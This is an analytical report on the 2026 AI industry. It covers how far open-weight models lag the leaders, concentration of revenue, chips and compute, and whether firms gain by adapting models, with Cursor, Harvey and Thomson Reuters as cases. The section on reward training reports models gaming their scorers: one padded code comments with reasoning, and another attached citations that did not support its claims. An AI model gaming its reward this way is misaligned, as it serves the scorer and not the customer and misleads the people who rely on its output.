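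| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's task length when the leader's is 3 hours | Follower's task length when the leader's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 5.7 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 4 months | 2.7 times | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours |

Within each row, the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's stays the same, but the difference in hours grows fourfold as the leader goes from 3 hours to 12. When progress speeds up, the ratio also grows if the follower stays 5.7 months behind, and the follower's task length falls from two thirds of the leader's to little more than a third. To keep the ratio at 1.5 with a four-month doubling time, the follower would have to cut its lag to 2.3 months.

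Allowing a model more computing per task can help as much as several months of progress. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from handling 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when its token limit was raised from two million to ten million. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, a firm could make up some of the lag by allowing them more tokens per task.

### Whether capability is spreading

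In all the measurements from 2026, open-weight models match earlier public closed models within months, and they keep getting more capable. It is less clear that they are catching up with the leading models. The lag may have shortened since 2023, but progress has also sped up, so a shorter lag may not mean a smaller gap in capability. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests and long tasks than on the benchmarks that developers advertise. Developers now release their strongest models to selected customers first, or keep them inside the company, so fewer organizations may have access to the most capable models even as less capable ones become easier to get.

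To settle the matter, an independent body would have to keep a large set of private tasks, including many that take people days, and run every leading model on them with the same token budget. It would also need access to models before release. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's and could run such tests if other developers admitted them too. For each closed model, the evaluators would record when staff first used it, when customers could pay to use it and when an open-weight model matched it. They would also have to count closed models that haven't been matched yet, because an average of only the matched ones would leave out the longest delays.

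The leaders' advantage in task length depends on the lag relative to the doubling time. If the leaders' task length doubled every 5.7 months and the lag from first internal use fell from eight months to four, their advantage would shrink from 2.6 times to 1.6 times, and capability would be spreading even at the frontier. If the lag stayed at eight months but the doubling time fell to three months, the advantage would grow to 6.3 times.

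## Who holds the compute, the revenue and the customers

Control of the industry may remain concentrated even if capability is spreading through open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and two developers receive more than half of customer spending on language models. This matters even to a firm that never trains a model, because companies that own scarce chips or sell the most popular models can raise prices or serve the largest customers first.

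### A measure of concentration

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers make most of the sales. Competition authorities often measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each market share gives large suppliers more weight in the index. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose index is 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small suppliers of similar size scores close to zero. American authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

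Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates that suppliers earned about $20.7 billion from language models in the first quarter of 2026. The index in the table is calculated from that report's shares.

| Supplier | Share of revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.4% | 986 |
| OpenAI | 29.0% | 841 |
| Google | 12.1% | 146 |
| Microsoft | 7.2% | 52 |
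| Tencent | 4.8% | 23 |
| Baidu | 3.6% | 13 |
| Alibaba | 2.9% | 8 |
| Meta, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and ByteDance (squared separately) | 4.1% | 5 |
| Others (too small to matter) | 4.8% | – |
| Total | about 100% | about 2,075 |

The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,075, which is highly concentrated by American thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 88 percent of that figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 4.8, so the market is about as concentrated as one with five equal-sized suppliers.

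Counterpoint may have overestimated Anthropic's share. Its estimate implies revenue of $6.5 billion for the quarter, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over those three months. Growth at a steady rate would have brought in only about $4.4 billion. That would lower the index to about 1,900, still above the threshold.

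The result depends more on how the market is defined. Chinese suppliers earn most of their money in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell. Without the five Chinese companies in the table, the index rises to about 2,600. The 89 percent in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* is a share of a narrower market that leaves out Google and Microsoft. Even if the two companies split that 89 percent equally, the index would be at least 3,960.

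### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the industry. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, which designs chips and has others make them, accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute. That share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for chip designers. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips of their own design, so a firm can avoid Nvidia more easily than it can avoid TSMC.

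Ownership of compute is more evenly spread. Researchers count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the next four owners: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that these five American companies held 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their shares give an index of about 1,240. If no other owner was larger than Oracle, the index for all owners could not have been much above 1,380, so ownership was only moderately concentrated.

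Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, but Epoch AI doubts that it adds up to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, because they also need chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents many to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five leading developers was using in December 2025.

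| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million then in operation. That total is an estimate that assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was about half. The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller developers' language models and open-weight models.

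### Whether two developers will take most of the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, much less than their share of language-model revenue. But their share of compute is growing. OpenAI roughly tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in world compute in the year to late 2026 at 2.6-fold.

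If the two developers grow faster than the total, their share after t years is

share = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, uses signed contracts to reach similar numbers. He estimates that the two companies take about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent of what is added in 2027. He also discusses a future in which they take 70 to 80 percent in 2028. The last column of the table uses 30, 45 and 70 percent, with the world's total assumed to grow 2.6-fold each year.

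| End of year | Developers grow 4-fold, world 3-fold | Developers grow 4-fold, world 2.6-fold | Patel's shares of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 2027 | 33% | 43% | 38% |
| 2028 | 43% | 67% | 58% |

In all three columns, the share rises to about a quarter in 2026. The columns differ widely by 2028, so whether two companies will then use most of the world's compute depends on small differences in growth rates that nobody can forecast well.

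Patel says the trend exists because the leaders can outbid everyone else. Renting a megawatt of AI compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and he says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Other developers can sometimes make more by renting out their chips than by using them. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a competitor, all of one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

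But the leaders' bidding raises the price of compute. To get 70 percent of new compute in 2028, Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta or Amazon might still refuse to sell that much. The leaders also earn less per megawatt when they hold back their best models. Epoch AI points out that once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep up fourfold growth, investment in chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

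This competition already raises costs for smaller firms. By May 2026 the rental price of processors had risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Such an increase would raise the compute cost of adapting a 70-billion-parameter model from about $16,000 to $21,000, which few firms would notice. It would matter much more to a firm that runs rented processors all year to serve its customers.

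### Who makes the models

Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. American organisations made 59 and Chinese ones made 35. These figures show that universities have largely stopped building large models, but they are a poor measure of competition among the leading developers, because one company can release several notable models in a year and most notable models are not at the frontier.

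The leaders also disclose less than they used to. For several of the most expensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer publish the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time.

A small group of companies also makes the strongest open-weight models. In 2026 these models came mainly from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and from Amazon in the United States. Amazon and Alibaba can fund theirs from their other businesses. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up and financed DeepSeek. Moonshot has relied on private investors, including Alibaba, and Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

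Few of these developers earn enough from their models to pay for their research. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Counterpoint, DeepSeek had 140 million monthly users but only 0.2 percent of revenue. The supply of new open weights therefore depends on a few investors and parent companies, who could change their minds, as Meta did.

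### Revenue and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI accounted for a little over $40 billion of the August total and Anthropic for about $65 billion. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes, which cites the company's filing.

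The comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, even though Amazon keeps part of it. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through partners. Both companies' revenue also includes sales to consumers and very large companies, so it is a poor guide to what smaller firms buy.

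Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, has better data on that and sells no model of its own. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of its customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time, according to The Decoder. By July the figures were almost 44 and almost 40 percent, and OpenAI was again gaining customers faster, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Ramp's data covers more than 70,000 American companies, but it over-represents technology firms and misses many large enterprises. It also counts how many firms pay each supplier, not how much they spend. A firm that pays both is included in both percentages, so they are not market shares and cannot be used to calculate an HHI.

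Ramp's spending data suggests that growth has slowed among its customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that their AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October, which would compound to about 22 percent over a year. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 25 percent in the three months to the end of October. One month is too short to establish a trend, but the difference suggests that much of Anthropic's growth came from customers unlike Ramp's.

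Routing services record actual use. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in July 2026 customers of one such service, Vercel's AI Gateway, spent more on Anthropic's models than on anyone else's, despite their higher prices. Such data is useful for tracking which models software developers choose when switching is easy. It leaves out customers who buy directly from a model's developer or through a large cloud contract, as well as firms that run open-weight models on their own machines. Revenue data also leaves out this last group, since a firm that downloads a Qwen model pays Alibaba nothing.

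Shares of tokens and shares of spending can also give opposite impressions. If an expensive model handles 20 percent of the tokens at $10 per million and a cheap one handles 80 percent at $1, the expensive one accounts for 71 percent of the spending. Token share is a better measure of which models are used most, while spending is a better guide to who can afford the next training run.

Figures for consumers differ even more. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which gave ChatGPT 46.4 percent of AI assistant users at the end of May, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. The HHI for those shares is more than 3,000. It is about 1,630 using Counterpoint Research's counts for April, largely because they include more than a billion users of Meta's assistant. Counterpoint counted 65 million monthly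 Claude users in the first quarter, while Sensor Tower counted 245 million in May. Growth alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Sensor Tower's finding that ChatGPT lost its majority after January is more useful than either index, because it compares figures from the same source.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one supplier can meet the whole demand more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most advanced AI models tend in this direction, because training one costs a great deal and serving another customer costs very little. Scarce talent, data and compute, along with intellectual property, make entry harder still. A supplier's average cost is

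average cost = fixed cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and each pays $2 to serve a million tokens. If one sells 5 quadrillion tokens a year and the other sells 1 quadrillion, their average costs per million tokens are $4 and $12. At a price of $6 per million, the larger developer would make a $2 profit, while its rival would not cover its total costs.

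Serving customers now costs more than this argument assumes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research and training. If half of a developer's costs are fixed, a competitor with the same fixed costs and half as many customers has an average cost per customer 50 percent higher. That is a serious disadvantage, but a developer with a better product or richer investors could survive it.

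A larger market may not make room for more AI developers. Existing developers spend much of their extra revenue on better models, which raises the amount a newcomer has to spend to match them. In many other industries, a larger market supports more suppliers because each needs only a certain number of customers to cover its fixed costs.

### Entry, switching and falling prices

Three years after GPT-4, however, there were still several suppliers at the frontier, whereas a natural monopoly should end with one. The leader has also changed, as Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to overtake OpenAI's by the summer of 2026. Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, so its success shows that a well-funded rival can catch the leader, but not that a small one can.

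Anthropic is committed to paying for vast amounts of computing capacity, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A supplier in that position has a strong reason to keep customers happy, however large its market share. The HHI does not measure how easily customers can switch, and two suppliers whose customers can switch in an afternoon may compete harder than ten whose customers are tied to long contracts.

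Open weights weaken the argument further, because a company that hosts a downloaded model pays none of the fixed cost. Patel says it is fairly simple to buy a rack of Nvidia processors, download Kimi's weights, offer the model on OpenRouter and earn more than the compute costs. Many hosts can therefore sell the same model, and their competition limits what anyone can charge for an ability that an open-weight model already has. This helps explain why the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen so quickly.

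Patel's figures also suggest that competition is weaker at the top of the market. If the leaders earn up to $50 million from compute that costs $10 million to $15 million, their customers are paying several times the cost of serving them. Some of the difference pays for research, and some may be a temporary result of scarce chips. But if several suppliers offered equally good models, they would probably have cut prices until much of the difference was gone.

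The evidence fits a market with a few suppliers of the newest abilities and many suppliers of older ones. A firm that needs to sort complaints or read contracts can choose among several developers and many hosts, but one that needs the best coding agent has only two or three realistic choices and will probably pay a price based on what the agent is worth to it.

### What competition authorities have found

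Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments keep the market open to newcomers, for instance by stopping leaders from selling below cost to drive out rivals. If that fails, they suggest regulating the leading developers like public utilities. Authorities have so far paid more attention to the ties between developers and the cloud companies that supply their compute.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue or equity, and some rights of consultation or control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and talent, and more expensive for the partnered developers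 to switch clouds.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In July, the authority concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at 1,800 or more. The authority recommended considering special rules for both companies, partly because fees and technical obstacles discourage customers from switching. A smaller firm that runs an open-weight model on one of these clouds may therefore find it easier to replace the model than to move to another cloud.

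## Whether an adapted model beats a general one at a firm's own work

In March 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, the 50-billion-parameter finance model that supporters of renting often cite. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. It did well against the open models of its day. On a task that required finding company names in a text and matching each to the right company, it scored 64.8 and the best of three rivals scored 58.8, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025).

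OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) tested it on financial tasks, and GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on several, including judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions that need arithmetic. OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance, whereas Bloomberg had decades of financial documents to train on. Many people concluded that a firm wastes money by training its own model, because the next general model will overtake it.

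But training BloombergGPT took only about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly half as much as GPT-3 took three years earlier. GPT-4 was trained with far more compute and had extensive post-training, which BloombergGPT lacked. The comparison is therefore evidence against training from scratch on a modest budget, but it provides little evidence about adapting a model that is already good. In the 2023 tests, smaller models trained for a single task still beat GPT-4 at some of the work, such as identifying how two names in a sentence are related.

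### Four ways to adapt a model

The lightest method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The firm writes instructions, and retrieval software finds relevant passages in the firm's documents and adds them to each request. This works well for facts that change, because the firm can correct an error by editing a document. It fails when the search misses the right passage, or when the model can't apply the passage it receives.

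C3 AI sells business software that uses a proprietary "Type System". This system does not appear in public text, so general models had never learned to program with it. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that retrieval alone passed 11 percent of an internal coding test that C3 designed and ran itself. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60 percent, but took roughly two minutes to respond. C3 now trains its own model, Narwhal, using its code, documentation and feedback from use, and has repeated the process for five generations as better open models appeared. Both scores are for methods that involve no training, so they are the baseline C3 wanted to improve on and don't measure Narwhal's improvement.

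Light fine-tuning changes the model slightly. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of parameters W and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists a width of 7,168. A square table of that width holds 51 million parameters. With a rank of 64, the firm instead trains two smaller tables, B (7,168 by 64) and A (64 by 7,168), which together hold 0.9 million parameters, or 1.8 percent as many. Training these is often enough to teach the model a format, a tone or a way of classifying documents.

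Even light training can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Thomson Reuters, the publisher of the legal database Westlaw, tried LoRA early on and found that its models got better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others. According to research cited in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), the company's own account of its later model, instruction-following tends to suffer first. A model that knows more law is still of little use to a lawyer if it ignores the jurisdiction or format the lawyer specified.

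Continued pre-training goes deeper. It extends pre-training to the firm's documents, updating all the parameters, and it can teach a large body of knowledge. To limit forgetting, firms mix in general text. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used 200 billion tokens in three roughly equal parts: Thomson Reuters documents, synthetic rewritings of those documents, and general text, code and mathematics. They selected this from more than 19 trillion tokens. For a model with 17 billion active parameters, that takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule, less than 2 percent of what Arcee used for Trinity Large. (Their own estimate is twelve times higher, but it assumes that the processors ran at 85 percent of peak speed.)

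Replaying general text did not prevent forgetting, partly because the team started from a finished chat model whose post-training the new text eroded. They tried gentler options: LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each preserved more of the model's general ability but taught it correspondingly less about law. After post-training, none of these models did better in either respect than one that had skipped continued pre-training altogether. What worked was to train hard and then average the result with the earlier model:

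merged parameters = m × parameters after training + (1 − m) × parameters before

A small m keeps most of the old model. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of tokens and m, and found that strong training followed by a small m beat gentle training on both legal and general tests.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning in a copy of the firm's product, where the model practises with the tools it will have once deployed and a program or another model scores its work. This mostly changes which tools the model chooses, how much it checks and when it stops. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding editor, runs a duplicate of its production system for this purpose.

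The main risk of training with rewards is that the model learns to satisfy the scorer instead of the customer. During Cursor's training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the command line. Cursor had to add rewards to correct such habits. Chen and colleagues rewarded well-supported citations, but their smaller model learned to attach a citation more easily than to attach the right one. The share of claims without any citation fell from 13 percent to about 1, and the share that the cited source fully supported rose from 47 to 65 percent, but the share that the source contradicted hardly changed.

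Firms can combine these methods. Cursor gave three versions of a small Qwen model different amounts of its continued pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned more reward during reinforcement learning.

### How Composer 2, Tenet and Thomson scored

Three firms have published enough to compare an adapted model with the open-weight model it came from. All scores in the table are percentages.

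| Adapted model | Test | Who designed it | Who ran it | Base model | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | CursorBench | Cursor | Cursor | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Composer 2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Outside researchers | Cursor | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench | Outside researchers | Cursor | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Tenet | Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | Harvey | Vals AI (base), Harvey (Tenet) | 10.8 | 19.7 |
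| Tenet | LAB Contracts | Harvey | Harvey | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Tenet | APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor | Harvey, in its own software | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Tenet | Redline Bench | Crosby | Crosby (base), Harvey (Tenet) | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Thomson | Average of ten legal categories | Thomson Reuters and outsiders | Thomson Reuters | 73.3 | 78.4 |

Every adapted model beat its base model, but in most rows a company with a model to promote designed or ran the test.

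### Composer 2

Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It chose this model partly by testing how well the candidates predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then continued the model's pre-training on a mix of mostly code, and followed that with reinforcement learning on a large set of software tasks.

The odds of success rose 2.8-fold on CursorBench, but only 1.5-fold and 1.8-fold on the two public tests. Even the public-test figures may overstate the effect of the training, because Kimi K2.5 did worse in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's. Moonshot reports that it scored 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's 73.7. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model adapting to Cursor's tools, which benefits Cursor's customers but would help little anywhere else.

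CursorBench may also be the better test. Cursor built it from its engineers' real sessions, and the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests. The requests are shorter and vaguer, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 or more. An editor's customers pay for performance on work like this. But nobody outside Cursor can check the tasks, and competing models had to work in software that Composer had trained in.

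Despite that advantage, Composer 2 did not beat the best general model of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 percent on CursorBench and also scored higher on both public tests. Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 points on CursorBench and cost less to run.

### Tenet

Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms, built Tenet on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, using a rank-64 LoRA and roughly 150 processors for two months. In each assignment, the model gets a short request like one a partner might send, searches a client's files and writes the finished document. Another model grades the document against a checklist averaging 50 items. The reward depends on the share of items satisfied and the number of legal issues resolved, with a bonus for a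 perfect result.

LoRA was enough for Harvey, though it had been too weak for Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training, perhaps because Harvey was teaching the model how to work rather than adding legal knowledge. Tests of legal knowledge fit this explanation. On the hard questions of Scale AI's professional reasoning benchmark, the score rose only from 36.0 to 36.8 percent, which was not statistically significant.

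The exact LAB scores come from *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work*, published by Fireworks, which supplied the training platform. LAB counts a task as completed only if the document satisfies every item. If the 50 items were independent, raising the pass rate on each from 95.6 to 96.8 percent would be enough to raise the share of completed tasks from 10.8 to 19.7 percent. The rule makes sense for legal work, where one missed clause can ruin a contract, but "twice as many tasks completed" does not mean that the model is twice as good. Tenet still fails about four in five tasks by this standard.

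The base score is also uncertain. Harvey took it from Vals AI, a testing firm whose results it found closest to its own methods. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with different software and a different grader, and unadapted Kimi K3 passed 26.7 percent. That is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's run, so the two scores can't be compared directly. On LAB Contracts, which has 50 held-out tasks, the 2-point gain is one extra task.

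Harvey reports that Kimi K3 scored 58.8 percent on APEX Agents and Tenet scored 74.0, but the Kimi K3 figure comes from Mercor's standard software. When Harvey ran unadapted Kimi K3 in its own software, which gives the model direct command-line access to the files, the score rose to 67.5. The software therefore accounts for 8.7 points of the 15.2-point improvement, and training for the other 6.5. Redline Bench may be the cleanest evidence for Tenet, because another company designed it, Harvey used that company's standard software, and the model had never trained on its tasks. The gain there was 6.2 points.

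Training helped more with some of Harvey's narrower jobs. One is due diligence for company takeovers, where a single task can involve 80 million tokens of documents. No general model or coding agent satisfied more than 43.8 percent of the checklist. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached 46.1 percent in software that let it divide the reading among helpers. Training raised that to 60.1 percent, largely because the model learned to delegate more. In another project, Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to fill tables with facts from up to 10,000 documents. The trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations. Harvey ran both comparisons itself and calls the diligence results early.

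### Thomson

Thomson Reuters adapted its model most extensively, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. It first changed how the model handled politically sensitive subjects, then did the continued pre-training and merging. Next it trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally it used reinforcement learning with its own legal research tools. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that hundreds of the company's experts helped choose the tasks, write examples and judge the results.

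Chen and colleagues say the training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading developers. The overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5, which put Thomson ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 and 1 point behind Claude Opus 4.8. But a third of that rise comes from one test of political neutrality, on which the score went from 51.5 to 97.3. The 5-point gain in law is a better measure of the improvement a law firm would notice.

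The company's strongest claim is about citations in legal research. Kardos-Nyheim reports that Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources support, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson had access to Westlaw and Practical Law, while the other models had only the open web. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same research tools.

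| Model, with the same tools | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Thomson's base) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Given the same tools, the unadapted base model supported its claims slightly better than Thomson did. Training improved completeness, the share of necessary points that a report covers, by 5 percentage points in law and 12 in tax. Chen and colleagues emphasise a larger gain in factuality, from 0.71 to 0.83, but they measure it against the version whose political behaviour they had just changed. That change had lowered the model's research scores, and much of the later training only restored them.

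The company's blind comparison has a similar problem, because Thomson again had the legal databases while its rivals had web search. Thirty-five of the company's attorney-editors wrote 3,035 requests and chose between Thomson and a rival. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 percent of cases and the rival in 26 to 33 percent. When they compared Thomson with a version that could search only news, the full system won 57 percent of legal requests and lost 24 percent. That margin is similar to Thomson's lead over its rivals, so the databases may account for most of the preference.

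Thomson kept most of its other abilities but got worse at programming, and its score on Terminal-Bench fell from 54.0 to 48.3 percent. This matters little for reviewing contracts, but it could matter if legal agents come to rely on writing small programs.

### Newer general models and abandoned projects

An adapted model also has to compete with general models that come out while the firm is training it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 with no special legal training, averaged 78.1 in Chen and colleagues' legal tests, compared with 78.4 for Thomson. In tax, Kimi K3 scored 86.7 and Thomson 85.1. Thomson Reuters could have got nearly all of its improvement in law by waiting for GLM-5.2. A single change of base model made an even bigger difference on LAB, where Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks in Artificial Analysis's run and its successor, K3, passed 26.7 percent.

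Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small* compares the smaller version of Thomson, which has 35 billion parameters, with Google's Gemma 4, a strong general model with 31 billion. The comparison shows where the trained model was competitive.

| Legal test | Thomson-1.0-Small | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam questions | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Law school exam questions | 72.2 | 87.4 |
| Understanding contracts | 67.3 | 73.2 |
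| Lawyers' everyday requests | 90.2 | 81.2 |
| Research reports | 85.0 | 74.0 |
| Harvey's LAB (average score, not all-or-nothing) | 73.4 | 34.2 |

The general model was better at exams and at reading contracts, while the adapted one was better at producing work in the form lawyers want. That fits Tenet's results, in which training barely changed legal knowledge but improved long assignments. It also suggests that a firm should not judge an adapted model by public exams. Thomson Reuters wrote the everyday requests and research tasks, so its model had an advantage on them. But the company has published the small model's parameters under an academic licence, so outsiders can run their own tests.

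The work a firm does to adapt one model can still be useful when it switches to a new base model. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters has changed its base model nearly half a dozen times. The company can reuse its documents, checklists and test cases each time, which is why its researchers call the process a "model factory".

Companies rarely announce failures, so the published successes are probably a favourable sample of all the attempts. Harvey dropped an earlier custom model in favour of several rented ones. Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI* reports that Harvey's annual recurring revenue then grew from $50 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million in November 2025, as it concentrated on fitting its product into lawyers' daily work. This shows that a company can grow quickly without its own model, though it doesn't prove that dropping the model helped. Harvey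 returned to training only when better open-weight models were available and its bills for rented ones had risen sharply.

### When adapting wins

On each case, a better model is worth its lead in success rate times r, the cost of fixing an error. An adapted model's lead changes as new general models appear, so its total benefit is

requests per month × r × (lead in success rate, added up over the months)

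Suppose a firm processes 10,000 documents a month, each error costs $20, and its adapted model starts with a 5-point lead in accuracy that shrinks steadily to nothing over eight months. The lead averages 2.5 points, so the adapted model avoids 2,000 errors and saves $40,000. With 500 documents a month it would save $2,000, which would hardly pay for preparing the data. If the lead stayed at 5 points for two years, the firm with 10,000 documents a month would save $240,000. Lower running costs would add to these savings.

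Whether a firm should train a model or use more compute at inference also depends on how many cases it handles. Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen model write three answers and then combine them in a fourth step. This averaged 71.2 across four groups of tests, while Thomson averaged 71.9 with a single answer and about a quarter of the compute. For a few hundred difficult cases a month, combining answers is simpler than training a model, but for millions of routine ones the extra compute quickly becomes expensive.

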